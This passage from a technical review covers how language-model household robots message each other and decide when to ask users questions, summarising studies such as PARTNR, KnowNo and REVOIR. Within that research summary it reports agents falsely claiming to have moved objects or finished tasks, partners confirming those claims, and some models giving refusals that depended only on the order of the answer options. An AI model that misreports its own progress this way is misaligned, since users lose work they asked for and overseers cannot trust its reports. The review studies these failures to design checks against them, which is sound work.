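They call these mentions "hallucinated or forecasted". An agent that says it has moved a kettle it never found is making a false claim, but an agent that proposes looking for the toy food named in the user's instruction is making a plan, even if neither agent has seen it yet. The counts combine the two, so they don't show that 60% to 69% of mentions were false.

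Some of these mentions came from a successful exchange. The agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. With costed messages, one agent told its partner where it had put the pineapple and gave the exact call for placing the food beside it. The pair completed the whole task, while the silent pair completed a third of it. Yet the program classed two of the four things named in that message as seen by neither agent.

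The same problem affects a second measure, which compares what the two agents believe exists. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür define an agent's beliefs as everything it has seen plus everything its partner has named. They then subtract the overlap in what the agents have seen from the overlap in what they believe. For costed messages the difference was −0.15, which suggests that talking drove the agents' beliefs apart. But part of this apparent disagreement comes from the definition, because when an agent names an object neither has seen, the object is added to the receiver's beliefs and not to the sender's. Leaving out the things neither had seen changed the difference to +0.19. That figure is a recalculation from the same episodes, and no agents were run with the unseen objects removed from their messages.

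The transcripts are better evidence that some messages did harm. In one episode with free messages, the agents had to collect an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack in the entryway and then put them on a dining-room chair. On the first turn, the robot said that the kettle was already in the entryway. The humanoid correctly reported that it couldn't find the kettle there, but accepted the robot's claim one turn later. When the robot later said that it didn't know where the kettle was, the humanoid corrected it. They agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack, and the humanoid reported placing the kettle on the chair. After 34 messages they had completed none of the task, whereas the silent pair had completed 83% of it.

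In several costed episodes, one agent reported that a stage was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with work left to do. This fits the results for costed messages, where success fell by 18 percentage points but the share of the task completed fell by only 4. When messages were free, agents also kept sending nearly identical status updates.

### One exchange about a mug

Suppose the user has asked for a blue mug. The first robot is in the kitchen, where it has seen a closed cupboard and two white mugs on the counter. It has also looked into the study from the doorway but hasn't seen the desk.

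In a grounded exchange, the second robot sees the blue mug in the study and sends, "The blue mug is on the study desk. Please fetch it." The message names the mug, the study and the desk. Two of these three are new to the first robot, so the novelty is 2/3. The first robot drives to the desk and confirms with its camera that the mug is there before calling `pick`.

In an ungrounded exchange, the second robot hasn't seen a blue mug but guesses that the mug is in the kitchen. It sends, "The blue mug is in the kitchen cupboard. I'm getting it." The message's novelty is 0 because the first robot has already seen the cupboard and neither robot has seen the mug. The first robot stops searching and waits while the second drives to the kitchen and finds the cupboard empty. If the second robot reports success anyway and the first confirms the report, the user doesn't get the mug.

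With the same knowledge, the second robot could have sent a more useful message: "I haven't found the blue mug. It might be in the kitchen cupboard. Can you open it?" This names the same two things and also scores 0, but the first robot is standing beside the cupboard and can check it in a few seconds. Naming something nobody has seen is useful when the sender presents it as a possibility and the receiver can investigate, but harmful when the sender presents the guess as an observation.

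### When a task requires messages

Messages help most clearly when an agent can't find out what it needs, or finish the job, by itself. Liu and colleagues created two versions of each of 96 household tasks and compared broadcast messages with no messages. In the parallel version, both agents could enter every room. In the sequential version, each agent was confined to its own rooms, so the two had to meet at a door to hand over objects.

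| Model | Parallel, with messages | Parallel, silent | Sequential, with messages | Sequential, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 83% | 72% | 82% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 87% | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | 80% | 58% | 37% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B-VL | 46% | 27% | 7% | 4% |

Messages helped all four models in both versions, and three gained far more when they had to hand objects over. Qwen3-8B-VL still failed almost every sequential task, so adding a message channel isn't enough if the model can't use it.

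Adding agents that could not talk to each other could lower the success rate. With Qwen3-32B-VL on the parallel tasks, one agent succeeded 58% of the time and four silent agents 47%, with the same total number of steps. Four agents that could talk succeeded 84% of the time. Adding a fifth agent lowered this to 74%, partly because agents more often tried to grab the same object.

Liu and colleagues made grounded messages easier to write than in PARTNR by giving the agents a list of places where each target object might be and the current progress on the task. An agent with a progress report has less reason to believe a partner's claim that everything is finished. Agents still falsely claimed completion in 1% to 1.5% of episodes, all of which failed.

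In both versions, the success rate was 12 to 13 percentage points higher in episodes where one agent asked another to do something specific, such as grab an object, and 10 to 16 points lower in episodes where agents asked each other about their state or location. The questions didn't necessarily cause the lower success rate, since agents asked more of them in episodes with more objects and more reports of being stuck.

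Zhu and colleagues went further by having agents send each other proposed divisions of work. Each message lists the steps the sender will take and the steps it wants its partner to take. In one of their Minecraft tasks, the first agent knows which item someone has ordered, and the second knows which agent has to craft it. The first agent might promise to hand over wooden planks and ask the second to craft a table and put it in a chest. Fixed code checks that the two agents' plans fit together and then creates a commitment. The second agent has to do its part only after an inventory check shows that it has received the planks.

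This design prevents the failure in the kettle episode, because a sentence can't count as a delivery. With the hosted model DeepSeek, agents using it completed all 768 test cases, compared with 766 for ordinary dialogue, and used about a third as many output tokens. When Zhu and colleagues let commitments cover several steps instead of one, success on unfamiliar task templates rose from 91.3% to 98.1%, and the agents made about a third fewer decisions.

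Agents can keep all their commitments to each other and still fail the user's task. In one test, Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave one agent misleading feedback about who should do the crafting. The agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled every one, but none of the 480 trials satisfied the original task. The harness therefore has to check the user's request as well as the agents' agreement. The experiments used only two agents, unchanging worlds, reliable messages, and tasks with two possible assignments. They compared different ways of communicating, so the results show how to make messages efficient and reliable, but don't measure how much a household team would gain from communicating at all.

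### When agents could find out for themselves

PARTNR agents can often manage without messages. The humanoid's action list included everything the robot could do, so it never needed the robot for an action it lacked, although Dongre and Hakkani-Tür write that neither agent could solve the tasks alone. Of everything that either silent agent had seen by the end of an episode, both had seen 92%. A message could save the agents a search, but it rarely supplied information they couldn't have found themselves.

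In such cases, an agent needs to judge whether a message is worth sending. Seo and colleagues built a planner for this called PCE. A language model lists the assumptions behind its possible actions, such as "the mug is in the study" or "my partner has searched the study", and arranges them in a decision tree. Each path through the tree ends in a physical action or a message, which receives the score

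U = L × G − λC.

L is the estimated probability that the path's assumptions are true, G is how much the action would help if they are, C is how much travel or how long a message the action requires, and λ sets the weight of C. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

As an example with invented numbers and λ = 1, suppose the first robot estimates a 40% chance that the blue mug is in the study. Going there has a gain of 0.9 and a cost of 0.3, so it scores 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.06. The robot also estimates a 70% chance that its partner has already searched the study. Asking has a gain of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, so it scores 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.25, and the robot asks. Now suppose the robot last saw its partner leaving for the garage and lowers the 70% to 10%. Asking then scores 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the robot goes to look in the study.

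In ten household episodes with GPT-4o mini, pairs of PCE agents finished in 42.8 steps on average and sent 1.7 messages. Four systems that relied more on conversation took 46.8 to 64.0 steps and sent 6.0 to 10.2 messages. Most of this advantage didn't come from the messages, since PCE took 45.4 steps when Seo and colleagues removed them, still fewer than any of the other systems. When they made PCE resolve everything it could by message before acting, it took 46.7 steps.

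The pattern was similar when twelve people each worked with an agent. Teams took 72.4 steps with PCE, 75.7 with an agent that never sent messages, and 114.3 with one that sent a message before every physical action. Participants complained that constant messages interrupted their work. They also found the silent agent hard to trust, because they couldn't tell what it was doing. A few well-chosen messages therefore saved little time compared with sending none, but made the agent easier to work with.

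Zhou and colleagues tested four other models on PARTNR and added an action called Talk, which broadcasts a message. They compared silent agents with untrained agents that could talk, and with agents trained by their LLawCo method.

| Model | Silent | Talking, untrained | Talking, LLawCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 49% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73% | 70% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59% | 60% | 61% |
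| Qwen-3-14B | 64% | 70% | 74% |

Without training, talking in PARTNR lowered success for the two models from 2024 and raised it for the two from 2025, although Gemma gained only one point. Four models are too few to show that newer ones use messages better, but the result is another reason to be cautious about applying the findings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to current models.

LLawCo has the model examine its own failed episodes and write five general rules, or laws, such as keeping an accurate record of where objects are. The model then selects successful episodes that follow the laws, writes a justification for each action based on a law, and trains on the result. Qwen-3-14B succeeded 74% of the time with the full method and 67% when Zhou and colleagues trained it on successful episodes without the laws. But they didn't train a silent agent in the same way, so the trained agent's gain over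 a silent one can't be credited to communication alone. Even after training, Llama-3.1-8B did worse than its silent version.

### What separates the gains from the losses

Neither the number of messages nor whether they were free explains the results. Free messages did worst in Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's tests but helped all four models in MECoBench. PCE agents succeeded with one or two messages per episode, while the PARTNR agents that sent about four did worse than silent ones.

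Messages help more when agents need each other to complete the task. The largest gains came from tasks where agents had to hand objects to each other. When both agents could search every room, a message could at best save time, and a false one could stop a search that would have succeeded.

The second difference is whether anything outside the model checks or supplies the facts. GenCoord verifies each handover, and MECoBench reports progress. In the PARTNR dialogue tests, an agent could announce that it had moved a kettle, and its partner could check the claim only by searching. These studies also differ in their models, tasks and simulators, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. A direct test would run the same PARTNR tasks with a current model in three conditions: no messages, ordinary messages, and messages in which the harness marks every object the sender hasn't seen.

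A designer can add such marks without waiting for the test. The harness already records what each robot's cameras have detected, so it can attach the source of a claim to the message:

```
from       robot_2
claim      blue_mug is on desk_1 in study
basis      seen by robot_2, 40 seconds ago
request    robot_1: pick(blue_mug)
```

The model writes the claim and the request, and the harness fills in the basis for the claim from the log. If the log contains no sighting, the basis reads "not seen", and the receiving robot can treat the claimed location as a place to look. An auditor can later use the basis to distinguish an observation from a guess. For a claim such as "the mug is delivered", the harness should attach the evaluator's verdict. One agent's confirmation of another's claim should never be enough to end the task.

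The receiver can also help improve messages. In the system of Li, Bai and colleagues, the agent that receives a message judges whether it was useful and adds advice to a list that both agents consult before writing the next one. For example, the receiver might add that the sender should say when it last saw an object. Such a list can make messages more relevant, but the harness still has to check whether they are true.

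## Deciding when the agent should ask the user

The second robot can report where it saw a mug, but only the user knows which mug they want. The household robot can ask, but a question interrupts the user, and the robot could find out many things without asking.

### Questions, confirmations and notices

Thea, the harness built by Wang and colleagues, gives the model two actions for talking to the user. `query_user` sends a message and waits for the reply, while `notify_user` sends one without pausing the robot. The model can use `query_user` to offer a choice or to ask for approval of one action, and the two kinds of reply carry different amounts of information.

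| Message | Example | Does the robot wait? | A sensible default if no reply comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Do you want the white mug or the blue one?" | Yes | Bring the likelier mug |
| Request to confirm | "The blue mug is cracked. Shall I throw it away?" | Yes | Leave the mug where it is |
| Notice | "The cupboard is locked, so I'm bringing a mug from the counter." | No | Carry on |

When the robot asks the user to confirm an action, a "yes" tells the robot what to do, but a "no" rules out only that action. If there are three mugs, the robot may need two requests to confirm, when it could have asked a single question about which mug the user wants. A notice takes the least attention, but the user can object only if they hear it in time, so it suits actions that the robot can reverse.

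In Thea, the model asks the user a question only if the stored record of the scene and the current camera images don't resolve its uncertainty. The question can include identifiers and pictures of the candidate objects, so that the reply refers to a specific object, such as `mug_2`, rather than using a phrase the robot has to interpret again. Thea also stores settled answers as standing preferences so that the user doesn't have to answer the same question again.

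### Asking the user or looking again

A robot that is unsure what to do can also act on its best guess or look again with its own sensors. Whether to ask or look depends on where the missing information is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, propose a way for software agents to tell the difference. A model suggests several interpretations of the user's goal and estimates the probability of each possible next action under each interpretation. The total uncertainty about the action then splits into two parts:

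H(action) = I(action; goal) + H(action | goal).

The agent should ask the user when I(action; goal) is large, which means that different interpretations of the request lead to different actions. For example, the household robot should ask if it would fetch a different mug under each interpretation. When H(action | goal) is large, the right action is unclear even with the goal fixed, so the agent should inspect its environment. If the robot knows that the user wants the blue mug but not which cupboard holds it, it should open the cupboards.

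The same researchers examined 19,022 moments from τ-bench, a test in which software agents handle requests from customers of shops and airlines. In 89% of them, the missing information was in the environment rather than known only to the user. An agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B completed 28% of tasks when it could both ask the user and check the environment, 25% when it could only ask, 23% when it could only check, and 17% when it could do neither. The balance between asking and checking may differ in a kitchen, where checking with a camera is less reliable than querying a booking database.

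### When a question is worth its price

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate when a question is worthwhile for a robot that has just failed at a task. The robot can choose a repair based on its own diagnosis, or ask a person what went wrong and then choose. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong one costs 10 more, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start again. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it costs on average

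p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.

A question costs 3, for the interruption. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. Asking therefore costs on average

3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

Acting and asking have the same expected cost when p, the probability that the robot is right, is 5/8.5, or about 0.59. If the robot is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected cost is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act.

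For a question with price c and a wrong repair with extra cost w, the threshold simplifies to

p\* = (0.8w − c) / 0.85w.

With w = 10, it moves as follows:

| Price of a question | Ask if p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | Never ask |

If the penalty for asking is above 8, a question isn't worth asking, however poor the robot's diagnosis is. Even with no penalty, asking is worthwhile only when the robot's diagnosis accuracy is below 0.94, because the person is sometimes wrong and the robot follows their answer.

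The probability p describes the robot rather than the difficulty of the problem, so a robot whose model is bad at diagnosing a failure should still ask the user, even when the failure is easy to diagnose from the camera images.

### Testing robots on failures with known causes

To use the threshold, a designer has to know p, but real failures are rarely labeled with their cause. Pathak and Krishna therefore made a simulated robot arm fail on purpose. To cause grasp failures, they weakened the grip, increased the object's weight or reduced its friction. To cause detection failures, they hid or removed the target, dimmed the lights, or used a name the robot didn't know. They then trained small classifiers to identify the cause from each sensor's data, and tested whether the results held under changes such as new camera angles.

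The classifiers diagnosed grasp failures with 0.99 accuracy from force and gripper readings, but at most 0.55 from images. They diagnosed detection failures from images with up to 0.91 accuracy. Some of this contrast comes from the simulator, which doesn't show grip strength, weight or friction visually. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy object.

The checks also matter for a third set of failures, in which the robot could not place an object because its container was closed, full or out of reach. An image classifier scored 0.998, but only 0.605 on images from new camera angles. It had learned to use the container's position in the image, which revealed when the researchers had moved it.

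Pathak and Krishna then showed the images to six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. On grasp failures, none scored above 0.40, the score from always naming the most common cause. On detection failures, the best reached 0.42, less than half the classifier's accuracy.

Some models' apparent caution depended on the order of the answer options. They mostly answered that the cause of a failure could not be determined when that option came last, but when Pathak and Krishna moved it to the start of the list, these refusals almost disappeared in three of the six combinations of model and failure type they tested. Qwen2.5-VL's refusals on grasp failures fell from 100% to between 3% and 6%, and in one version of the test it picked the second option in 33 of 35 cases. Two models from the Cosmos family kept refusing to diagnose grasp failures in either order.

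The models' stated confidence was no more useful. Qwen2.5-VL rated its confidence at 50 out of 100 on every grasp failure. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

The models also failed to account for the penalty for asking a question. With an accuracy of about 0.32 on grasp failures, a model should ask when the penalty is below about 5.3 and act when it is higher. Pathak and Krishna tested stated penalties of 1, 3, 6 and 10. Three models always asked, whatever the penalty, and a fourth asked in 77% of cases even at a penalty of 10. Llama-3.2 asked in fewer than 30% of cases even at a penalty of 1. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in 11% to 89% of cases depending on the wording of the prompt, but how often it asked didn't follow the penalty.

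Asking still improved accuracy a great deal. In the four models for which Pathak and Krishna report the result, one answer raised it to between 0.70 and 0.81, close to the answerer's own 0.80.

However, the answers came from a script that described each cause in much the same words as the list of options. When the researchers rephrased them more naturally, for example as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.77 to 0.48 for Cosmos3-Nano. The other two models lost 3 and 6 percentage points. A harness can reduce this problem by letting the user pick from a list or by repeating the model's interpretation to them.

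The script also ignored what the models asked, so the study can't show how much harm a poor question does. Neither of the two models whose questions Pathak and Krishna analysed ever asked an open question about what had gone wrong. They tended to ask about a cause they already favoured, even when they had just refused to give a diagnosis.

### When the robot's own sensors are the better source

For grasp failures, the robot's force readings already showed the cause. When Pathak and Krishna gave six models these readings as ten lines of text, four scored between 0.46 and 0.54. With 35 test cases, that is only two to five more correct answers than they would get by always naming the most common cause. Adding the text did not improve Cosmos-Reason2's score, with or without images.

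Qwen2.5-VL improved only when it had the text and the images together, from 0.31 to 0.51. If reading the sensors costs 0.5, its choices on grasp failures compare as follows:

| Choice | Expected cost if a question costs 3 | Expected cost if a question costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the images alone | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Read the force data, then act | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Ask, then act | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Asking the user is best when a question has the lower cost, and reading the sensors is best when it has the higher one. But the small classifier was far better than the agent at interpreting the same force data. If the harness ran the classifier and the robot followed its diagnosis, the expected cost would be about 1.6, which is lower than that of asking even if the question itself added no cost. For failures like these, a designer should improve the robot's use of its sensors before adding questions.

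All six models Pathak and Krishna tested are much weaker than today's leading ones, so the accuracies and ask rates may not hold for those. Designers can still use the calculation if they measure p for their own model. Pathak and Krishna recommend staging each type of failure before deployment, measuring how often the model diagnoses it correctly, and measuring again when the model, the environment or the costs change.

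### KnowNo: asking when more than one action remains plausible

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use a different rule, called KnowNo. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε, and the robot asks often enough to stay within it. The procedure has six steps:

1. A language model proposes four possible next actions. The harness adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
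2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score. Comparing single letters avoids a bias that arises when options have descriptions of different lengths.
3. Before deployment, the designer runs steps 1 and 2 on N example situations and labels the correct option in each. The error on an example is 1 minus the score of the correct option.
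4. The designer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This value is q̂. With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, it is the 341st error.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. These options form the prediction set.
6. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

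In an example from Ren and colleagues, a user asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter. The plastic bowl scores 0.44, the metal bowl 0.41, and two irrelevant actions 0.08 and 0.03. Only the two bowls score above the cut-off of 0.21, so the robot asks which one the user means.

Steps 3 to 5 use conformal prediction. If the new situation comes from the same distribution as the examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of falling within the first 341. When it does, the prediction set contains the correct option, and a person who answers correctly will pick it. The 85% is an average over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds for 99% of such sets.

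The guarantee holds even if the model's scores aren't accurate probabilities, but a worse model leads to more questions. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, a robot planning with PaLM 2 asked for help in 67% of cases. With GPT-3.5, it would have had to ask in 86% of cases to choose correctly about as often.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest score given to a correct action in each sequence, so the guarantee covers the entire plan.

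It also depends on whether the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects, whether the person answers faithfully, and whether the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen tests, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because choosing the right bowl doesn't ensure that the gripper picks it up.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adapts the method to robots that may be unable to do what the user wants. The system samples ten possible movement sequences from a trained policy, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words. A model then scores the distinct outcomes, along with the option "none of the above". If one outcome remains in the prediction set, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person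 to take control and correct the movement, and the correction also serves as training data.

This approach separates questions, which take a person little effort, from physical help, which takes much more. With it, people had to help during 6% of the robot's steps in a cup-placing task, counting each question as one step. The share was 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed.

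The model that scores the outcomes can still overlook what the user meant. If the user asks the agent to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sampled movements use the right-hand hole, the model may approve them without considering that the user could be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list the possible intentions first and score the outcomes under each one, which led to fewer unnecessary questions.

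### Guaranteeing success or minimising cost

KnowNo limits how often the robot fails, but it does not account for how much each failure matters or how much the user minds being asked. Microwaving a metal bowl and bringing the wrong mug each count as one failure. In a food-sorting test with a target success rate of 75%, the robot asked at 58% of its steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Many of the questions were useful, since the robot planned correctly in 41% of trials without help. But a user might still prefer a few misplaced items to a question on nearly every errand.

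If the score of 0.44 for the plastic bowl were an accurate probability, Pathak and Krishna's rule would have the robot ask when a question costs 3 and act when it costs 6. KnowNo has the robot ask in both cases. The cost rule doesn't guarantee any success rate, and it can lead to bad decisions if p is wrong. Pathak and Krishna measure one value of p for each type of failure, so the robot asks about every failure of that type or about none. With KnowNo, the robot can respond to the particular situation and ask only when there are two bowls.

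How well it does this depends on the model's scores. *AmbiK* (2025) tests this with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one ambiguous and one clear. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, sort the ambiguous ones by how the robot should respond:

| What the robot needs to know | Share of pairs | Should it ask? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preference, such as which mug to use | 42% | Always |
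| Common sense, such as what to toast bread in | 42.5% | Rarely |
| Safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave | 15.5% | Rarely, but an obvious question does less harm here |

KnowNo and two related methods performed poorly with four models released between 2022 and 2024. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the probabilities a model gives to its words are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. KnowNo's guarantee still holds when these probabilities are unreliable, but the robot then has to ask about things it should know.

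A designer can combine the two approaches by grouping actions by the harm they could do and calibrating KnowNo separately for each group. A failure rate of 15% may be acceptable for choosing a mug but not for choosing what to put in the microwave. The stricter group will need more calibration examples, because the threshold for a small ε depends on rare errors.

### When the user can correct the robot afterwards

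If the robot brings the wrong mug, the user can correct it, which provides the same information as answering a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such corrections in a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation so far. To calculate V_ask, the value of asking a question, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under each possibility, updates the weights, and estimates how well the robot could then act. It then subtracts a penalty for making the user read the question and write an answer.

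If the robot gets only one attempt, the value of acting, V_act, is the expected reward R of its best action, after costs. If the user can correct it, the value becomes

V_act = R + E[R′ − C],

where R′ is the reward from acting again after a correction and C is the cost of the correction. R′ is zero if the user accepts the first attempt. The robot asks only if V_ask is greater than V_act.

For example, a robot might be 80% sure that the user wants the white mug. Bringing the right mug earns a reward of 1, and asking a question and getting the answer subtracts 0.1. If the robot gets only one attempt, its expected reward is 0.8 for acting immediately and 0.9 for asking first, so it should ask.

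If the user can send the robot back for the other mug, a wrong guess subtracts 0.1 for the correction and 0.2 for the wasted trip. The robot guesses wrong in 20% of cases, so acting is worth 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, and the robot should bring the white mug without asking. Asking would be better again if the wasted trip subtracted more than 0.4.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested agents on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When this user could correct a wrong answer, agents using REVOIR asked it fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose with every other method in this test.

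Giving a model more time to reason did not have the same effect. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification, and its answers did not improve consistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

Another test of REVOIR used ADAPT, a text simulation of cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, agents using REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, agents using REVOIR satisfied about 50%. An agent that always asked satisfied almost the same share but asked eleven times as many questions.

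The household test did not allow corrections, and REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. The evidence that it adapts to corrections therefore comes only from conversations, where a wrong answer takes the user a few seconds to read. On a robot, REVOIR would also have to account for the travel time, battery use and any damage from a wrong attempt. It also looks only one question or correction ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after another one.

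### Actions that can't be undone

A user can correct a robot that brings the wrong mug, but not one that has broken it. Chen and colleagues list irreversibility among the main differences between controlling a robot and controlling a computer. Pathak and Krishna's formula can represent it as a higher cost for a wrong action. With a question at a price of 3, the threshold becomes:

| Extra cost of a wrong action | Ask if p is below |
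|---|---|
| 3.75 or less | Never ask |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

The threshold never rises above 0.94, because the person can be wrong too. One answer may therefore not be enough. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks one question still acts wrongly 6.5% of the time, which is far too often if it is throwing away someone's medicine. In 5% of cases the person's answer is wrong, and in another 1.5% the answer is unhelpful and the robot falls back on a bad guess.

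When the robot cannot reverse an action, it should stop after an unhelpful answer instead of acting on its guess. It may catch a mistaken answer by naming the object and the consequence and asking the user to confirm, unless the user repeats the mistake. It is safer still to replace the action with one the robot can reverse, such as putting the medicine on a tray, so that the user can check it and correct a mistake.

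Asking for confirmation before every change is less useful. On τ-bench, a method that asked for consent before actions that changed a record raised success only from 17% to 21% and lengthened the average task from 29 steps to 34. Those figures don't count the harm that confirmations prevented, but they are a reason to reserve confirmations for actions with serious consequences.

A harness can require the user's confirmation so that the decision to ask doesn't depend on the model. Wang and colleagues already use fixed checks to block unsafe movements before they start, because a physical action has no undo command. A designer could add a check that blocks `discard(mug_2)` until the user has approved that action for that object, and the check should never count silence as approval.

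The robot may also need to move before it can safely wait. Pathak and Krishna point out that a robot holding an unstable object should reach a safe state before it speaks. If its grip on a mug is slipping, it should put the mug down before asking. When the reply arrives, the harness should check the action's start conditions again, since someone may have moved the mug while the robot waited.

### The user's limited attention

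How much a question disrupts the user depends on what they are doing. Suppose a robot's guess is right half the time and a wrong action is 10 points worse than a right one, so acting on the guess loses 5 points on average. If asking loses 3 points, perhaps because the user is reading nearby, the robot should ask. If the user is on a call and asking loses 6, it should act on its guess or look again.

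REVOIR lets users set a word budget. In the tests on factual questions, messages within the budget had no penalty, and the penalty for longer messages rose steadily to 1 at twice the budget. But the length of a message doesn't measure how disruptive it is, since even a three-word question can wake someone up.

A designer can also make each interruption more useful. The robot can combine its questions, asking about the mug and the drink together. It can ask before it sets off and drive to the counter while it waits, since it has to go there whatever the answer is. Stored preferences also reduce the number of questions, but they should be easy to change, because a user who always wanted the white mug may buy a new one.

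The penalty for asking a question also has to affect the decision. The models in Pathak and Krishna's tests ignored the penalties in their prompts, so the harness should compare the expected losses from asking and acting itself, using measured accuracy and a penalty that the user can change. If the harness chooses to ask, the model can write the question.

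## Training and testing agents that ask questions

An agent with an `ask_user` action may still use it badly or not at all. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, let three models ask questions about simulated office tasks with missing instructions. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Never asking is one of five errors to test for:

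| Error | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | The robot picks one of two different mugs and hopes | Give it requests that fit both |
| Asking too often | It asks "Which mug?" when there is only one | Include clear requests |
| Asking what it could see | It asks what is in the cupboard beside it | Put the answer within reach of its camera |
| Asking too late | It asks after carrying a mug to the user | Count the earlier actions that depended on the answer |
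| Ignoring the answer | The user says "blue" and the robot brings white | Repeat the run with a different answer |

An overall success rate mixes these errors with missed grasps and wrong turns, so an evaluator has to measure asking separately.

### Training by reinforcement learning

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) used trial and error to train an agent to ask questions. In their task, Ask-to-Act, a simulated robot has to fetch a particular object after a vague request, such as to bring "the cup". The home may contain several cups that differ in colour, size or location. At each step, the model chooses one of 116 oracle skills or writes a yes/no question about an object's appearance, size or location.

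The researchers gave another language model, Llama 3, a text description of each training scene and told it which object was the target. It listed the steps the robot had to complete and the question sequences that would identify the target. These lists determine the reward for each step:

r = 10S + 2.5G + U/K − 0.05B − 0.01

S is 1 if the task is complete, G is 1 if the robot has reached an intermediate goal, U is 1 if it has asked a useful question, and B is 1 if it has asked a question beyond its budget. Each is 0 otherwise. K is the smallest number of questions that can identify the target, so useful questions earn at most 1 in total. The last term discourages wasted steps.

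The researchers trained a half-billion-parameter model in 63 scenes and tested it in 20 others. Some test tasks were also harder than the training tasks, with three or four objects to tell apart instead of two.

| Agent | What it receives | Success, new scenes | Success, new scenes and harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | Camera images | 25% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | Text about what it has found so far | 62% | 49% |
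| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | Text about the whole scene | 96% | 95% |
| Small model, trained on example runs | Camera images | 48% | 34% |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | Camera images | 90% | 65% |
| The same method, with asking disabled | Camera images | 34% | 22% |

A program that chose a random object of the right type, then moved it without error, succeeded in 37% and 24% of cases. Without questions, the trained agent did no better than this program.

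Rewarding useful questions was essential. When Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded only intermediate goals, the agent asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary in new scenes but succeeded in 35% of tasks. It never succeeded when they rewarded only final success.

Even the best agent asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary, which may be because the reward penalizes questions so lightly. An extra question loses 0.06 points, including the step penalty, while success gains 10. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. Training an agent for users who dislike interruptions would require a much larger penalty.

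GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show that current models need this training. Even GPT-4o, when given a text description of the whole scene, improved from 56% to 96% success in new scenes with a few examples in the prompt. The trained agent's advantage came from exploring and recognising objects in camera images as well as from asking questions.

### Testing whether an agent abstains

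Asking a question is one way to abstain, or withhold an answer or action when necessary information is missing. People often leave out such information. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 50 people write 500 questions for a robot about videos of indoor scenes, and 32.4% of the questions lacked information the robot would need.

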